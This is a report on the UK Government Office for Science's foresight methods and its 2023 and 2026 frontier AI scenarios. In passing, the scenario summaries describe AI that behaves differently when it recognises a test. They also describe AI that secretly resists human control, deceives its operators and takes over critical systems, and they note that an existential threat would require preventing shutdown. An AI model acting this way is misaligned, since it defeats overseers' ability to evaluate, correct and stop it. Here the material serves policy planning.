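The most detailed example in the Government Office for Science's 2024 Toolkit is a Delphi survey by the Food Standards Agency. The agency invited 300 people from universities, government, industry and charities to say how the British food system might change over ten years. The results guided its research programme for the next two years. GO-Science also ran a stress-testing workshop for Defra and the Environment Agency on how to make environmental monitoring, including networks of sensors, more resilient. The Toolkit does not give the workshop's outcome.

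GO-Science's own Net Zero Society project combined several of the tools. Participants mapped drivers of change, then built four scenarios for 2050 from two axes, one for social cohesion and trust in institutions and the other for economic growth and technological progress. The scenarios became the starting point for computer models and discussions with members of the public.

These cases show that officials have used the tools and, in the food agency's case, that the results influenced research priorities, but not that the policies turned out better. A later GO-Science case study, *Futures Toolkit* (2025), nevertheless says that better long-term planning makes policies "more likely to succeed", and gives the food survey as its only specific example. The Toolkit itself is more cautious, saying that it will be hard to prove afterwards that futures work led to a particular improvement. It advises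 involving decision-makers throughout.

### The Trend Deck

Teams that lack time to research their own drivers can start with the Trend Deck, a set of cards on long-term changes. GO-Science made it by combining other organisations' published horizon scans and shared early versions only within government. In June 2021 it published *Trend Deck Spring 2021*, the first public edition, with 118 trends in ten sections: climate change, demographics, economics, health, infrastructure, natural resources, governance and law, skills, technology, and urbanisation.

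A trend here means a pattern of change based on long-term data, usually described as increasing, decreasing or continuing. Each card has a headline, a short explanation, a graphic and links to the sources. One health card, for example, covers the rapid worldwide increase in dementia. The headline may be enough for a workshop that covers many trends, while the rest of the card can help with a longer discussion of one trend. The cards do not discuss what a trend means for policy, which GO-Science left to users. It also included blank cards so that users could add their own trends.

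The technology section of *Trend Deck 2021* has ten cards, on internet use, online government services, digital identities, connected devices, wearable devices, fact-checking by internet users, healthcare technology, private space companies, research spending and AI. The AI card reports an estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035. The healthcare card says that AI, robotics and digital medicine could greatly change the work of clinical staff by 2040. Neither card discusses risks from advanced AI.

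The AI card hardly fits GO-Science's definition of a trend, because its main figure is a forecast from a 2017 government review rather than a pattern in long-term data. The section also has no card on language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, a year earlier. GO-Science deliberately excludes weak signals from the Trend Deck and leaves them to horizon scanning.

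Trend data are a poor guide to sudden change because they consist of past measurements. The share of British adults not using the internet was 13% in both 2014 and 2019, which suggested little change in online habits. Then the pandemic pushed time online to a record high, and 99% of general practices in England activated systems for remote consultations. GO-Science acknowledged the problem and named the 2008 financial crash and COVID-19 as the main disruptions to its trends. It could not yet tell which of the pandemic's effects would last.

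GO-Science planned to update the Trend Deck regularly, but work on a new public edition has taken more than five years. The Cabinet Office's *Trend Deck Refresh* (2026), a contract notice, records an £18,000 award to SAMI Consulting for work in February and March 2026. Stotles' *Trend Deck Refresh 2*, a procurement website listing, records a second contract, worth £20,000, with the School of International Futures and gives autumn 2026 as the target for completing the update. On 2 December 2026, GO-Science's page *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* still announced no new edition. Officials may already have one, since earlier versions circulated inside government before publication.

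### Assessing new technologies

GO-Science also continued the older work of identifying promising technologies. It published *Technology and Innovation Futures* reports in 2010, 2012 and 2017. According to the 2012 edition, the first report drew on the views of 180 people and identified 53 technologies. After the second report, ministers chose the Eight Great Technologies, which included robotics and big data but did not list AI separately. By 2017 the eight had received a total of £600 million in public investment.

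*Technology and Innovation Futures 2017* examined which technologies could raise productivity, improve public services, enrich people's lives or give the government better evidence for policy. GO-Science collected more than 1,000 survey responses from technologists in universities and industry. It also analysed 20,000 patents, public research grants, about 100 articles and the market potential of more than 50 technologies. More than 80 experts then discussed the material at seven meetings.

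The experts found no wholly new fields and thought the greatest opportunities lay in combining existing or emerging technologies. A farmer, for instance, might use sensors, precise location data and new crop varieties together. The experts asked for better coordination between departments, common technical standards and more places to test inventions in real conditions. As an example of such a place, GO-Science cited a Financial Conduct Authority scheme that lets firms test new products under lighter rules. The authority had set it up after a recommendation in an earlier GO-Science report.

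In the 2017 report, GO-Science also returned to the old debate about whether government should pick winners. It argued that officials often cannot predict which use of a technology will matter most, so they should leave the search for "killer apps" to business and improve the conditions for innovation in general. This was a more modest aim than setting ranked priorities, as in 1995, although the government was still funding chosen fields.

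GO-Science called for debate about AI's long-term consequences and warned that machine learning could replace graduate jobs as well as unskilled ones. It had also published an overview for policymakers in 2016 on AI and the future of decision making. Later in 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. The experts could not have assessed an unpublished design, but a survey done every few years was always likely to miss developments like this.

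GO-Science now tracks technology more continuously. Its 2025 guide offers civil servants Rapid Technology Assessments, a classification of emerging technologies and a library of reports. GO-Science is also developing GOSInsights, a web application that gives officials its data and analysis. Only civil servants have access, so outsiders cannot check GO-Science's judgements as they could those in the published *Technology and Innovation Futures* reports.

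## Scenarios for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries endorsed a declaration on managing the risks of AI together. GO-Science helped prepare evidence for the summit. Between April and September it consulted more than 50 experts about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The resulting paper, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), accompanied *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 25 October.

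The experts disagreed widely about how fast AI would develop. Their estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never arrive. GO-Science warned that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not examine the inner workings of the leading models. It offered five short scenarios for 2030 instead of a forecast.

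The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), a longer report, contains the full scenarios and the evidence behind them. GO-Science dated it January 2024, but the department did not publish it until 28 April 2025, when much of the evidence was more than a year old. GO-Science admitted that it had worked quickly to meet the summit's deadline and might have missed some evidence and points of view.

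### From 32 futures to five

The obesity project used two axes to produce four futures. For AI, GO-Science wanted to vary more than two factors at once, so it combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. More than 70 people from universities, industry and government contributed.

The work began with 27 "sub-uncertainties", such as whether AI would learn to improve itself, whether computer chips would run short and how much global conflict there would be. GO-Science grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability, access (including who owns the systems and what limits their supply), safety, use and global cooperation. It then described two extreme outcomes for each, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible futures. For capability, one extreme is that AI in 2030 still only responds to requests under human oversight, and the other is an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself.

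To narrow down the 32 possible futures, GO-Science tested the outcomes in pairs. Five uncertainties make ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 combinations to check. Although this is more than 32, each combination is much easier to judge than a whole future. For example, experts might reject open access combined with high global cooperation, because governments would struggle to agree on controls for models that anyone can download. This would remove eight futures, because capability, safety and use could each still go either way (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A second rejection may remove fewer, since some of its eight futures may already have been removed.

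The checks left 13 futures. As few as four rejected pairs would be enough to get from 32 to 13, so a handful of judgements can eliminate more than half of the possibilities. The experts then voted on the 13 to help GO-Science pick five that were diverse and interesting. When it wrote the stories, GO-Science replaced the simple extremes with scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
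|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers build powerful autonomous agents in the late 2020s, and terrorist groups try to use them to make biological weapons. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, systems work much as their operators expect but put many people out of a job. In the Wild West scenario, the police and other authorities cannot keep up with fraud and other misuse of many moderately capable systems. In the Knife's Edge scenario, a company releases what it calls an AGI. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but the evaluators suspect it may behave differently when it recognises a test. In AI Disappoints, investors move their money from AI to fields such as fusion energy.

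GO-Science records that the experts associated low capability with open access, because small developers could catch up if progress slowed, and with less safe systems. AI Disappoints instead combines low capability with tightly controlled access and fairly safe systems. Such an unusual scenario could remain because GO-Science had removed only the most implausible pairs and wanted scenarios that would stretch officials' thinking. The five scenarios are therefore a poor guide to what the experts thought most likely.

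GO-Science also listed "wildcards", which it considered possible but not likely by 2030. One was a superintelligence that outperforms all humans at every task. Another was a popular movement to protect AI systems from people. The Horizon Scanning Centre had raised the similar issue of robot rights in 2006.

### What members of the public thought

GO-Science, supported by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, commissioned the research company Thinks to find out what members of the public thought of the five scenarios. The study covered the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each scenario, people's main concerns, and what might lead to a better future. GO-Science acknowledged that the study was smaller and quicker than it would have liked, and the experts it consulted wanted a large public dialogue to follow.

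Participants agreed that safety mattered more than other factors, such as how capable AI became. They held government and regulators responsible for safe development and for protecting jobs, and expected organisations that used AI to follow the rules and behave ethically. They also found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, probably in part because GO-Science had deliberately left any largely benign scenario out of the five they read.

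### The 2026 revision

By early 2026, AI systems were already more capable than those in the AI Disappoints scenario, which still struggle with multi-step tasks in 2030. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete on their own about half the time. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, cites METR's estimates of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months.

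GO-Science produced the new set with the science department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It kept the old uncertainties but separated labour displacement from use, now called "adoption", because widespread use of AI need not mean widespread job losses. It renamed "Safety" as "Security", which still covers AI that escapes human control as well as criminal use of AI. It also redefined the scales. A capability score of 1 now means the slowest progress GO-Science considers plausible, which would still make AI much more capable in 2030 than in 2026.

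The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability up to 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues at the present rate, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress accelerates sharply, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
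|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, the AI market falls in 2028 and public opposition to the technology is strong. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, which helps both small businesses and criminals. In Take-Off, AI systems secretly resist human control while the United States and China race to build better ones.

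Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful scenarios to compare for economic policy because the technology is almost the same in both. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies automate whole jobs and unemployment reaches recession levels. Only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, and much of the profit goes to American companies.

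GO-Science explains the main changes since 2023 in Annex C of its report, but a comparison of the scores turns up several others:

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Changes listed in Annex C | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Access 1 to 2, adoption 2 to 1 | Access is 3 in the main text |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Capability 3 to 1 | None |
| Augmented Growth | None | New scenario | None |
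| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption 3 to 5 | Capability 4 to 3, security 5 to 4 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Security 4 to 1, cooperation 2 to 1 | Access 1 to 2, adoption 5 to 4 |

The web edition's written descriptions of the charts contain more discrepancies with the main text. They put Slow Burn's security at around 5 rather than 4, and Augmented Growth's cooperation at around 4 rather than 5. These differences hardly affect the stories, but they suggest that a one-point change means little, especially since the scales changed too.

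The loss of the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario matters more. GO-Science merged it into Take-Off because both involved AI that behaves dangerously, but Unpredictable Advanced AI was the only scenario that combined very capable AI with open access, and the only one in which use lagged far behind capability. No 2026 scenario has either combination. Yet GO-Science reports that downloadable models match the best private ones after about three months, and accepts that legal or cultural barriers could hold back the use of very capable AI. A full repeat of the 2023 method with six uncertainties would have started from 64 (2⁶) possible futures and might have kept such a case. GO-Science describes the elimination and the vote only for the original set.

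GO-Science's wording on the worst outcomes also changed. In 2023 the UK government paper found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, and added that many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to gain control of critical systems, overcome the measures against it and prevent people from switching it off. A key finding in 2026 is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", with no mention of the experts who doubt it. GO-Science still claims only that such harm is possible, but it describes the danger more concretely. In the 2023 "knife's edge" scenario, evaluators only suspected deception, whereas in the 2026 Take-Off scenario the leading system deceives its operators and already controls critical systems.

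### Shocks, and a version for health

Besides stress-testing and backcasting, GO-Science recommends testing plans against three types of shock. The first is the failure of a policy that officials expect to work. For example, government and AI companies might agree on safety checks and then find that nobody can test a very general system for every possible use. The second is the end of a trend, as when one company pulls so far ahead that its large rivals can no longer catch up. The third is an unexpected event, which may be welcome. GO-Science's example is worldwide support for common safety standards.

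The scenarios are meant for every department, so they contain little about any single service. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of them, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, into its own version. The department assumed that advanced AI would arrive and focused on how the health and care system would use it. "Access" came to mean whether the system had the infrastructure to run AI on a large scale. "Adoption" included the risk that hospitals would become dependent on one supplier, and "global cooperation" included whether Britain should build its own AI or buy it.

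Officials extended the three stories further into the future and compared their effects on patients, staff, care services and inequality. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, partly to check that the stories were credible, and revised the stories based on the answers. This account is fuller than those GO-Science gives of most uses of its methods, but it does not identify a health policy that changed as a result.

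### Policy, probabilities and the choice of experts

GO-Science leaves new British policies out of the scenarios so that officials can test their own. If a scenario included a new AI law, officials could not use it to see what would happen without one. In 2023 this made every scenario troubling, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Augmented Growth was partly an attempt to balance the set with a more positive scenario, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule. Its high security score depends on safety standards shared by allies, including the members of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. Britain could hardly have helped set those standards without a policy of its own.

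The scenarios' lack of probabilities is harder to judge. GO-Science argues that people do not know the full range of possible outcomes for AI, and that more data or calculation cannot remove this deep uncertainty. In 2023 it had called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that depends on assumptions, often draws on a narrow group of experts and frequently misjudges technological progress. There is also an arithmetical reason to leave probabilities out. A scenario that combined six independent outcomes, each with an even chance, would have a probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and officials who saw that figure might dismiss a scenario they could still learn from.

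Officials with limited budgets need some idea of how likely each scenario is. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage, but only in the Take-Off scenario. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. A department without an estimate must still decide whether to buy the safeguard, so it will rely on an unstated guess. The health department made such a judgement when it set aside both scenarios in which progress slows.

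People can also learn from forecasts by scoring them. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Over many questions, the average shows whose forecasts deserve trust. There is no similar way to score a scenario without a probability.

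GO-Science could reasonably use both scenarios and forecasts. A probability for the whole Take-Off scenario would mean little, but forecasters could estimate the chance that British unemployment will pass a given level by 2030, or that AI will do a particular kind of work unaided. Departments could then use these estimates to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention. The 2023 paper noted that forecasting works better when combined with qualitative insight.

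The results also depend on which experts take part, because they help to choose the uncertainties, judge the combinations and review the stories. GO-Science names 16 outside experts who reviewed or advised on the 2026 set. Most came from universities and research organisations, and they included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. These experts know the technology well, but some of their employers profit from it. None came from a trade union, even though labour displacement had become one of the six uncertainties. GO-Science reports no new study of public opinion.

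### The slow trajectory and AI in late 2026

In both the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028. By 2030 AI outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software engineering, but it still has trouble with open-ended tasks and "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". An AI system made a breakthrough on its own four months after GO-Science published that description.

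"A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", by the AI company Anthropic (October 2026), presented a method whose core an internal Claude model had found without human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every possibility can take 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that every method must eventually face exponential growth of this kind, and researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard. The new method's running time grows more slowly than any exponential, which disproves the hypothesis.

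Models have done much less well on everyday research work. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. This resembles GO-Science's slow trajectory, in which skilled people remain better at open-ended work.

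The two results are compatible because a mathematical proof is much easier to check than a judgement about which finding matters. Slow Burn now understates AI's capabilities, since a slowdown after 2028 would not remove an ability that AI already had in 2026. Progress could still slow, and businesses could still adopt AI cautiously. A department could keep the scenario's weak growth and public opposition to AI, but assume that AI makes discoveries where a computer can check them and remains unreliable at more open-ended work.
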